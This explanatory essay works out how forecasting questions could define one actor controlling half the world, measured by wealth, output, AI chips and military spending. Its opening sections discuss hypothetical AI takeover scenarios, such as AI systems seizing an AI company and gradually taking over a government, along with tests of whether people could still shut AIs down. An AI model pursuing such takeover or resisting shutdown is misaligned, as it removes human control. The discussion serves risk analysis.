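An AI system usually has no shares or votes, so ownership rules don't establish when it is in control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, shows how hard such control is to define. In it, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical forecast when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and was at least as dominant over people as people were over other animals and plants in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 in the sceptical group.

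In the comments, a reader named Ryan asked whether this included people who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests. People might also enhance themselves until they gradually became AIs, or carefully choose AI successors to take over their resources. Two forecasters with the same expectations about AI could give dates centuries apart if only one counted such cases. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its definition of takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

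The study's main question was about existential catastrophe, defined as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Josh Rosenberg, one of the study's authors, told Ryan that the team had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia. After interviewing experts, they still couldn't write satisfactory resolution criteria for dystopia, so they dropped it. Their worried advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger.

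Ryan disagreed, estimating that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe expected from AI takeover. On that estimate, someone who saw a 20% chance of such a takeover would have to answer about 5%. The definition leaves out the rest because an AI takeover need not ruin the economy or kill nearly everyone. In one of Ryan's scenarios, AI systems gain control of an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and slowly take over its government. In another, they receive legal rights, compete peacefully and end up with most of the world's resources. In both scenarios, output could grow enormously and billions of people could still be alive.

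Ryan suggested that a better test would be whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Rosenberg thought this direction was helpful and said the main thing to define was AI control of resources and power. Ryan then added the condition that either nobody intended the AIs as successors, or somebody did but the AIs turned out to be seriously misaligned, meaning their goals differed from what was wanted. A sign of this would be that the people who appointed them would, in hindsight, much rather have had better aligned AIs or kept control themselves.

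Ryan's first test would cover the scenarios in which the economy booms, but a resolver would have to judge whether AIs could do something they haven't done. The best evidence might be who can operate the weapons and power stations, and whether people can still shut the AIs down. The test also sets a low bar for control, since an AI system that could release a deadly virus would pass even if it couldn't set tax rates.

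The added condition separates a catastrophe from a handover that people are happy with. Whether it was met would be even harder to judge, since the people who appointed the AIs might be dead, deceived or in disagreement. A question about control can leave the condition out, because a benevolent ruler chosen by the previous one still has control.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano attributes control to values rather than to people or organisations, which he treats as mixtures of conflicting values. He says that values control whatever resources are being used to serve them. These values can range from a moral theory to one politician's self-interest. On this account, an AI adviser running the economy would leave its human clients' values in control if it served them faithfully, but would put its own values in control if it pursued its own goals.

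Christiano's main concern is how long control lasts. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world, partly because the most important resources are people and no generation can fully control the next. But machines may do what their owners want indefinitely, so if 1% of the world's resources serve a particular set of values soon after human-level AI arrives, 1% might keep serving those values for a very long time. He considers this plausible but far from certain.

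It would be hard to write resolution criteria in these terms. One data centre might serve its founder's desire for status, its shareholders' desire for a secure retirement and its customers' curiosity at once, and no accounts show how to divide it among them. Widely shared values also look like enormous coalitions. For example, if most people want a comfortable life for their children, that value may already control half of the world.

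In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff defines takeover as the share of humanity's available resources that superhuman AI would ultimately control, whether or not people benefit. He estimates this share from reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the arrival of such AI. On his weighted average, a much more intelligent species captures about 6% of other species' resources when it appears, though individual measures, such as land or biomass, range from almost nothing to 50%. The average for governments and corporations, compared with individuals, is 20%. Different ways of combining the classes give estimates from 5% to 60%, with a mean of about 16% to 26%. He calls the exercise rough and says it required many subjective judgements.

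Freitas-Groff describes the line between what belongs to an organisation and what belongs to its members as ambiguous. A forecaster could count a government as controlling only what it spends, or everything its citizens own. The same problem would arise with an AI system that managed people's savings on their instructions.

His figures are also easy to misread as the probability of a takeover. An expected share of 20% could mean that AI is certain to control exactly 20% of resources, with no chance of reaching half. It could also mean a 40% chance of controlling exactly half and a 60% chance of controlling nothing. The chance of reaching half can't be higher than 40% in this case, because it can't exceed twice the expected share. For the range of 16% to 26%, the upper limit is therefore between 32% and 52%, and the actual chance could be far lower.

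### The actor clause

For the draft question, the simplest approach is to ask who can overrule whom. If people can still dismiss an AI adviser, they are in control, even if they always take its advice. This would miss the quiet influence of a company like Apex, in the 80,000 Hours scenario, but it gives the resolver something to check. With an actor clause, the draft reads:

> Will a single actor control at least half of the world before 2050? An actor is one person, company, state, coalition or AI system. A coalition counts only if a common body can give its members binding orders about the resource in question and the members have obeyed such an order even though one of them objected. Copies of an AI system count as one actor if they coordinate to pursue the same goals. An actor controls a resource if it can decide what happens to it and no other actor can overrule that decision. The power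 to forbid particular uses is not control. A company's resources count for whichever actor casts a majority of the votes at its shareholder meetings, directly or through companies that actor controls. If no actor does, they count for the company itself. Property held for someone else counts for whoever decides how to use it. No resource counts for more than one actor.

In the 2045 example, the founder controls 55% of the chips if her votes were a majority of those cast at the last shareholder meeting. Otherwise, the company controls that 55%. If the government has started deciding what both companies do with their chips, the government controls 75%. The answer is Yes in all three cases if "half of the world" means half of the AI chips.

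## Measuring a share of the world's wealth and output

"Half of the world" could also mean half of the world's economy, but an actor can have more than half of the world total on one economic measure and far less than half on another. Some widely quoted ratios aren't shares of a total.

### Wealth and output

Wealth is a stock, meaning what people own at a given moment minus what they owe. Output is the flow of what they produce over a period, and its standard measure is gross domestic product (GDP), usually given per year. Because a fortune is a stock, it can be a share of the world's wealth but not of its output.

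News reports often mix wealth and output. When Elon Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, AP's *Elon Musk's $1 trillion fortune* (2026) compared his wealth with GDP figures. In October, MarketWatch's *Elon Musk is now richer than any American ever* (2026) divided his $1.02 trillion by annual US GDP of $32.56 trillion and got 3.1%, compared with 2.3% for John D. Rockefeller in 1913. This is a reasonable way to compare fortunes from different centuries, but it doesn't mean that Musk has 3.1% of the American economy. The same fortune equals 12.5% of a quarter's output or 38% of a month's, because it equals about eleven days of American production.

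Dividing a company's market value by world GDP has the same problem. Market value is the price of all the company's shares, and it reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. If profits are π a year and grow at a rate *g*, and investors want a return of *r*, the shares are worth roughly

π / (*r* − *g*).

A company whose annual profits equal 1% of world GDP and grow by 3% a year has a market value of 25% of world GDP if investors require a 7% return. If they require only 5%, its market value is 50% of world GDP. A journalist could then report that the company was worth half of the world economy, even though its products and profits had not changed.

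### Revenue and value added

A company's revenue is a flow, like GDP, but adding up companies' revenues counts some output more than once. Suppose a power company sells electricity for $20 to a cloud company, which sells computing for $60 to an AI company, which sells subscriptions to households for $100. The three revenues add up to $180, but households received only $100 worth of services, and that $100 already includes the value of the computing and electricity.

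Economists avoid this by using value added, which is a company's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from others. In this example, value added is $20 for the power company, $40 for the cloud company and $40 for the AI company, for a total of $100. If these were the only companies in the world, the AI company's revenue would equal 100% of world output, but it would produce 40% of that output. A resolver for the Metaculus question on whether one AI company will dominate the world economy could defend either number.

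A company can also take over others without its revenue rising. If the AI company bought its two suppliers, its revenue from customers would still be $100, while its value added would rise from $40 to $100. Few companies publish their value added, but a resolver can estimate it from their accounts by adding staff costs, operating profit and depreciation.

### Borders and exchange rates

GDP assigns output to the country where it is produced, whoever owns the factory. In one scenario from Forethought, AI systems built in the United States direct workers in German factories. The factories' output counts toward German GDP, even if American companies own them and take most of the profits. Gross national income, a related statistic, would credit those profits to the United States. A question about who controls the factories needs a different measure from either, since the German government could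 tax them.

Economists also have to convert currencies to compare countries. *The Shifting Weight of Nations*, a personal essay on economic history, breaks a country's share of world GDP into its share of the world's people, its price level and its productivity. The price level affects this share only at market exchange rates, because purchasing-power parity values the same haircut equally in every country.

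Suppose one country produces $60 trillion at market exchange rates and all the others together produce $50 trillion, but prices in the others are a third lower. The country has 55% of world output at market rates. At purchasing-power parity, the others produce $75 trillion, and the country's share drops to 44%.

Market exchange rates are better for judging what an actor can buy from others, such as chips, oil or foreign companies, while purchasing-power parity is better for judging what it can do at home, including paying soldiers and building power stations. A question about control of the world is mostly about reach abroad, so market rates seem preferable. Their drawback is that they fluctuate. If the country's currency fell by 20%, its share at market rates would drop from 55% to 49% even if its output stayed the same.

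### The richest person and the most valuable company

The usual measure of a person's wealth is net worth, everything they own minus their debts. NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026) reports that the Bloomberg Billionaires Index put Musk's net worth at more than $900 billion on December 3, 2026. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) reports that the Forbes list for December 1 put it at $890 billion. Companies are usually measured by market value. Apple was the most valuable company on October 30, at $5.03 trillion, followed by Nvidia at $4.93 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026).

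The table compares Musk's $900 billion and Apple's $5.03 trillion with three totals. US GDP is $32.56 trillion, the figure MarketWatch used. World GDP is about $130 trillion, calculated from Forethought's figure of about 25% for the US share. The world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, is about $400 trillion by Forethought's estimate. The last three columns show how many times larger Musk's fortune or Apple's value would have to be to reach each threshold if the total stayed the same.

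| Numerator and denominator | Ratio | To reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, US GDP | 2.8% | Already past | 3.6 times | 18 times |
| Musk, world GDP | 0.7% | 1.4 times | 14 times | 72 times |
| Musk, world capital | 0.2% | 4.4 times | 44 times | 222 times |
| Apple, US GDP | 15% | Already past | Already past | 3.2 times |
| Apple, world GDP | 3.9% | Already past | 2.6 times | 13 times |
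| Apple, world capital | 1.3% | Already past | 8 times | 40 times |

Only the two rows for world capital compare a stock with a stock. Even these are not exact shares, because much of Apple's value lies in its software and brand rather than in machines. The world's wealth also includes land and homes, so the true shares are probably lower. The ten largest fortunes on the Forbes list add up to $2.8 trillion, or 0.7% of $400 trillion. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, calculated that Musk could give everyone on Earth $90 and still be the richest person alive. But $90 buys each person only one nice pair of jeans, so his fortune is small relative to the world.

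The multiples assume that whatever Musk gains, others lose. If his fortune grew while everyone else's stayed the same, he would need as much as everyone else combined to hold half the world's wealth, or about 440 times what he has. His wealth nearly tripled in the 18 months to October 2026. At that pace he would reach that amount in eight to nine years, but the estimate depends on two volatile share prices. MarketWatch reports that his fortune peaked at $1.32 trillion in June and was below $700 billion in August.

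Net worth can also understate what someone controls. Musk's stake in SpaceX is 48.4%, including options and share awards that he has not yet earned, and wealth rankings usually leave out the unearned awards. If he casts a majority of the votes, all of the company's resources count as his under the actor clause. Similarly, a company that borrows $90 billion to build a $100 billion data centre adds only $10 billion to its net worth but controls the whole data centre.

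Market value works better in questions that don't ask for a share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032. Such a company would be remarkable, but $10 billion is one forty-thousandth of $400 trillion.

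### Forecasts of American wealth inequality

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed forecasts of how AI will affect the distribution of wealth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

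Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, both as they expected it to develop and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI systems in 2030 outperform all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average and the moderate one 47%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

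One question was about the percentage of US wealth that the richest 10% would own. The median answers were:

| Group | 2030, as expected | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, as expected | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| AI experts | 72.9% | 75% | 75% | 80.1% |
| Superforecasters | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Public | 72% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

The starting point was 71.2% in 2023. In the study's main result, rapid progress raises this to 75% in 2030 and 80% in 2050, though the superforecasters expected no more than 75% in either year.

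The question's main sentence asked about the "top 10% wealthiest individuals", but the details below it defined the share by household, and the researchers later noted that it should have said households throughout. They will resolve the question with figures from Our World in Data. One economist pointed out that Federal Reserve statistics put the top tenth's share lower, in the high 60s. Changing the data source could therefore shift the answer about as much as rapid AI progress is supposed to by 2030. Participants who thought the question might become meaningless, for example because humans had gone extinct, had to enter 0%, so extinction would show up in the results as lower inequality.

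These forecasts provide very little information about control by one actor. The richest tenth of American households is roughly 13 million households, which compete with one another and vote for different parties. Their share of wealth would be 75% if they split that amount equally, but also if a single household owned 70% and the rest of the top tenth owned 5%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the top tenth last held 80% in 1939, when no single person or company controlled the United States. The question also leaves out the rest of the world and everything that governments own.

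The medians may also hide a split. One AI policy expert expected that by 2050 either nearly all wealth would go to a small part of the top tenth or there would be unprecedented redistribution. A forecaster with that view could give a middling number while thinking it unlikely to be right. Another participant, an economist, wrote of Anthropic's chief executive, "It is by no means a given that Amodei will own the world," and expected competition between AI companies to pass most of the benefits on to their customers.

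### Whether one economy could outgrow the rest

Under ordinary growth, no country is likely to reach half of world output soon. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050. At that rate, if the rest of the world grew by 2.5% a year, the United States would need about 113 years to go from a quarter of world output to half. To reach half by the end of 2049, it would have to grow by about 7.5% a year from now. The economists' 80% range for growth in this scenario is 1% to 7%.

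Forethought argues that growth could become much faster. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, and they produce more output in turn. In the simplest version of the argument there is no trade or copying between countries, and each economy follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is the same constant for everyone. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so a larger economy grows faster. If one economy starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, the formula sends the larger one to infinity at a particular date. No real economy could follow it that far, but the lead becomes overwhelming earlier. Halfway to that date the larger economy has 67% of world output, and nine-tenths of the way there it has 86%.

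The threshold in the argument is half of world output. A country with 25% could not pull ahead of the others if they traded freely with one another, because together they would be a larger economy and would grow faster. A country with more than half could pull ahead even if it refused to trade. Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States' share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. Multiplying 25% by eight would give 200%, so the calculation presumably uses the ratio of American to other output. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73% of world output.

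Forethought's main reason for doubt is that other countries could copy the leader's technology, as China and Japan did when they were catching up. Preventing this would mean stopping American companies from selling their best products abroad, which would cost them money and require a very large government effort. A small group that had seized power or a bloc of allies might make that effort. Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought thinks a country growing fast enough could accept such losses for a while.

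A commenter on Forethought's article was less worried about copying, because AI systems could replace the people who know the secrets, leaving foreign spies nobody to recruit. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a head start of months or years might outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

All of this depends on explosive growth, for which the evidence is mixed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, found such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but concluded that high confidence was unwarranted. Regulation and physical bottlenecks could slow it. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it will arrive.

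A single company would have a harder time. In Forethought's example, the company has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of physical capital, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then, more than the $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But Forethought estimates that capital would double once a year just after AGI, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion. According to a later note, the company's chances look better if AI has greatly improved its own software before the race begins.

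Even a country with 90% of world output might not count as one actor under the draft question. If its companies competed with one another and its government could not direct them, many actors would control that output.

### Prices, GDP and taxes

Shares of wealth and output depend on the prices used to measure them, and those prices could be misleading in a transformed economy. Suppose an AI company provides a thousand legal consultations that would have cost $100 each in 2026 and now cost 10 cents, while everyone else produces only $100 worth of housing. The company produces half of total output at current prices and 99.9% at 2026 prices. Current prices are probably the better guide to power, because they show what the company could get for its services. But they would understate its power if people couldn't live without the consultations and had nowhere else to get them.

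Prices might also disappear. An actor whose robots built more robots for its own use would sell nothing, so its output would have to be estimated from the prices of similar goods elsewhere. If it owned nearly everything, there might be no such prices to use. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study who expected the fastest growth doubted that US GDP would remain a relevant indicator. They wondered whether it would include production in space, and whether the United States would still exist. Forethought takes space seriously because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Question writers can state that production in space counts. For the other cases, measures that don't rely on prices would help.

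States can also tax or seize private wealth, so a rich person's share of wealth may overstate their control. Many economists in the study expected governments to respond to rapid AI progress with redistribution, but wealthy people can resist. Fortune reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million fighting a proposed California tax on billionaires that could cost him $13 billion. The draft question should count the power to tax or seize wealth as control only once the government actually takes over decisions about that wealth, as with a state's legal authority over companies.

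### The economic clause

For the draft question, output is a better choice than wealth. It doesn't halve in two months because of a share price, and it credits a data centre to whoever runs it, however much they borrowed. The clause should count value added by the organisations that an actor controls, not the GDP of the country it governs. The United States could then reach half of world output without producing a Yes, unless its government directed the companies responsible. The added text reads:

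In economic terms, an actor controls half of the world if it and the organisations it controls produce at least half of world output in any calendar year up to and including 2049. World output is the sum of all countries' GDP, plus any production outside the Earth that GDP leaves out. An organisation's output is its value added, meaning its sales minus what it spends on goods and services from others. Goods it makes for its own use count as sales at the price of similar goods. All amounts are in that year's prices at market exchange rates. A government does not control an organisation merely because it can tax or seize it, but if the government decides what the organisation does, the organisation's output counts as the government's.

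## Measuring a share of the world's computing power

A resolver can count the chips that run AI systems before those systems do any work, whereas world output can only be measured afterwards. If AI does most of the world's work, chips take the place of a labour force, and an actor that directs most of the chips directs most of that labour force. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) using today's most capable models, or billions using models that need less computing power. These agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now.

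Chips are also hard to get quickly. The American think tank CNAS (2026) said that chip production limits how fast compute can grow, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A lead in chips should therefore last longer than a lead in software, which rivals can copy.

### Which chips are in the total

The most detailed public data come from *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who has bought AI chips, by the research organisation Epoch AI. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

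Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so fewer were running by then, about 16 million if the delay is three months and about 12 million if it is six.

The delay between a chip's sale and its use can decide whether a group's share is above or below one half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading AI developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 31% of the chips sold, 38% of those running if the delay is three months, and 51% if it is six months.

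Chips can also sit idle for political reasons. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile had about as much computing power as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

The total also depends on whether ordinary computers are included. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* includes only chips above a performance threshold set just below Nvidia's best chip of 2021. That excludes phones and laptops, which are far less powerful but number in the billions. If a billion of them each had a hundredth of an H100's power, including them would add 10 million H100-equivalents, and an owner of 5 million would drop from 25% of the total to 17%. A fixed threshold would also become outdated. AI chips have become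 about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate the same money would buy about 400 times as much computing power in 2049 as in 2026, so even a phone might exceed the threshold by then.

### Operations, electricity and agents

Some companies disclose only how much electricity their data centres can use. OpenAI, for example, reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. But newer chips perform more operations per watt. The figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology* imply that an installed H100 needs about 1,470 watts, while a B200, a newer chip worth roughly 2.5 H100s, needs about 2,080. If one company had a gigawatt of H100s and another had a gigawatt of B200s, each would have half of their combined power capacity, but the second would have 64% of the operations. It also matters whether a power figure covers the whole data centre or only the chips, because the whole data centre draws about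 twice as much.

Peak operations can mislead too, because running a model also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Li (2026) describes an index that takes these into account in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Using this index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the older chips kept their capacity, the year's new chips provided 78% of the agent capacity but only 62% of the raw computing power. An actor that started with nothing and bought half of the new chips would have 39% of the world's agent capacity and 31% of its raw computing power.

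### One company's share

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, about 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. It says about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to customers such as Anthropic. Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's most advanced models, used only about 1.6 million.

OpenAI used slightly more than DeepMind, about 1.7 million, but owned almost none of them. It rents chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, running them on its own chips for its own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer may be unable to move hosted capacity to research. Including hosted capacity would add about 25% to OpenAI's total.

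| Share of the world total, end of 2025 | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Owned, out of chips sold | 25% | Almost 0% |
| Used for frontier AI, out of chips sold | 8% | 9% |
| Used for frontier AI, out of chips running (three-month delay) | 10% | 11% |
| Used for frontier AI, out of chips running (six-month delay) | 13% | 15% |
| The same, with models hosted by Microsoft | Not applicable | 18% |

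Google is far ahead of OpenAI in the first row and slightly behind in the next three. Control of a single data centre can be just as ambiguous. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and Anthropic as its user. Anthropic presumably decides what the chips do from day to day. SpaceXAI could still breach the contract and switch them off, and in a struggle for power the contract might not deter it.

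No company is close to half by any of these measures, but that could change well before 2050. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If both trends continued, OpenAI's share of running chips would rise from 11% to half in a little over five years. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic together and calls it naive. As the two companies take up more of the supply, their growth will depend on how fast the world can make chips, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

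### One country's share

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These figures, mostly from customs records, show the chips' location. The American share is higher when measured by the owner's nationality. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI and the cloud company CoreWeave owned about another 7%, bringing the American share to at least about 78%, and other American companies own some of the rest. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, which probably explains part of the difference between the two shares.

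The two methods can disagree much more than this. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records nine positions held by Swiss companies across the whole AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, since its companies hold one position and four are on its territory. Liu and Turobov note that neither kind of connection establishes government control. Under the actor clause, a state's legal authority over a company isn't enough either.

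China's share depends heavily on the unit. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

### What the estimates can miss

Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China would then have had about 2 million, or 10% of the chips sold worldwide. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put China's share between 8% and 15%. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

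The evidence is mostly indirect. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Ownership can be as hard to trace as shipments. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. A resolver who went by the company's headquarters would count those chips as Singaporean.

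The figures for American companies involve guesswork too. Nvidia says roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides up the revenue using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to owners for whom there is no full breakdown. Other details are in private contracts. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, another SpaceXAI data centre, but for simplicity the estimates include all of it under SpaceXAI. For DeepMind, the 90% interval is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 6% to 16% of running chips with a three-month delay.

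The estimates also go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a tenth of the total computing power all chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

### Bottlenecks

Stead and Hobbs cite Nvidia's 83% share of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026 as one of three figures showing how concentrated AI hardware is. By computing power, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of all AI chips at just over 60%. Both could be right, because Nvidia's chips cost much more for the same computing power. Its data-centre sales in 2025 were roughly $200 billion, about 16 times what Google spent on TPUs, but its chips provide only about three times as much computing power as Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that TPUs make up around three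 quarters of Google's 25% share of the world's AI computing power. Whichever share is used for Nvidia, it sells nearly all of its chips, and the buyers decide what to do with them.

The second figure is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing power. The ownership data don't support this. Those three, Meta and Oracle together own 71%. Meta has more than 10%, which leaves about 60% for the other four, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own less than that because the 60% includes Oracle's share. Even if the three did own two-thirds, the actor clause would count them separately, because they are competitors with no common body that can give them orders.

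The third is TSMC's 90% share of the most advanced semiconductors. As a bottleneck, TSMC has power over the supply of new chips but not over existing ones. If it stopped deliveries, owners would keep the chips they had but lose the growth that new chips would bring. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so without that year's new chips it would have ended the year at a third of its actual size.

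Other actors could also disrupt the chip supply. China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Memory chips are another bottleneck, and the US government restricts exports of the best AI chips. Each of these actors can hurt the others but also depends on them, which is a reason to treat a bottleneck as bargaining power rather than control.

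### Why a majority of chips may not be enough

Better software lets the same chip do more work. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, an actor whose software is six months ahead of a rival's gets three times as much work from each chip. If it had 40% of the chips and the rival had the rest, it would do two-thirds of the work. At the fastest rate, it would do 95%. These numbers probably overstate the effect of software, since part of the fall in costs comes from better and cheaper hardware.

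If everyone's software improves equally, an actor's share of computing power is as good a proxy as before. The proxy fails only when one actor has better software that others can't copy. So far, rivals have caught up fairly quickly. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in Epoch AI's October comparison of cyber capabilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was six to seven months behind the best closed models, even though China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

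More chips don't guarantee a better model either. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on their organisation's index of AI capabilities. Anthropic had added a lot of computing power by then, so this is weak evidence. A company may also use its chips for something that has little to do with power over the world. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its AI computing power to choose which posts and advertisements people see, although someone who worries about ideological power might count that too.

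### The compute clause

For the draft question, chips in operation are a better measure than chips sold, because a chip in a warehouse does no work. Capacity to run agents would be closest to a share of the world's labour, but the index for it is new, and raw operations are easier for a resolver to check. The performance threshold should rise with technology so that phones don't eventually count. The added text reads:

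An actor controls half of the world in terms of computing power if it controls at least half of the total computing power of all AI chips in operation, on Earth or elsewhere, on December 31 of any year through 2049. An AI chip is a processor whose main use is training or running AI systems and that can perform at least a tenth as many operations per second as that year's best-selling data-centre AI chip. Computing power means peak operations per second in the number format that AI systems most commonly use that year. Rented chips count for the tenant if it chooses what they run and the owner has no right to take them back at will. Otherwise they count for the owner. If a cloud company runs another developer's model for its own customers, the chips count for the cloud company. Smuggled and undeclared chips count for whoever controls them. Making chips, selling them or blocking their sale does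 not count as controlling them.

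## Measuring military capacity

An actor that controls most of the world's chips could lose them to anyone able to bomb its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will threaten to sabotage a rival that seems about to dominate them with AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A question writer might therefore prefer to ask whether an actor has half of the world's military power. The long-running statistics on military spending and national resources mostly measure what states put into their forces. Even an actor with most of the world's forces might be unable to overrule a small country with nuclear weapons.

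### Military spending

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the best-known figures on military spending. According to SIPRI (2026), world military spending was $2,887 billion in 2025. The United States accounted for 33% of this, China for an estimated 12% and Russia for an estimated 6.6%.

NATO's 32 members together accounted for 55%, so if an alliance counts as one actor, the answer to the draft question is already Yes. Under the actor clause they count separately, because NATO decides by consensus and can't give a member orders over its objection.

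The United States could reach half of world military spending by itself without much strain. All other countries together spent $1,933 billion, about twice as much as it did. If their spending stayed the same, the United States would have to raise its own from 3.1% of GDP to about 6.3%, which is less than the 7.5% Russia already spends. Hardly anyone would say that a larger defence budget had given the United States control of half the world.

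Spending is also a poor guide to strength. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) points out that spending measures inputs, so cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt contracts all raise it without adding capability. A year's spending also leaves out the ships and missiles a country bought earlier.

Accounting rules can also change the shares. The American share fell by 4.3 percentage points in 2025, partly because other countries spent more and partly because the United States approved no new supplemental aid for Ukraine. SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's spending, so part of the fall did not reflect any weakening of American forces. SIPRI also converts currencies at market exchange rates, which makes armies in low-wage countries look smaller.

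Some military spending figures are partly guesswork. About 79% of Russia's national defence budget is classified, and the regional totals leave out North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. A SIPRI researcher warns in European Pravda's *SIPRI* (2026) that the line between military and other security spending could blur as NATO members try to meet new spending targets.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

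Political scientists who study war often use a broader measure, the Composite Index of National Capability. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives scores for every state from 1816 to 2022. A state's score is the average of its shares of six world totals:

(total population + urban population + iron and steel production + primary energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) / 6.

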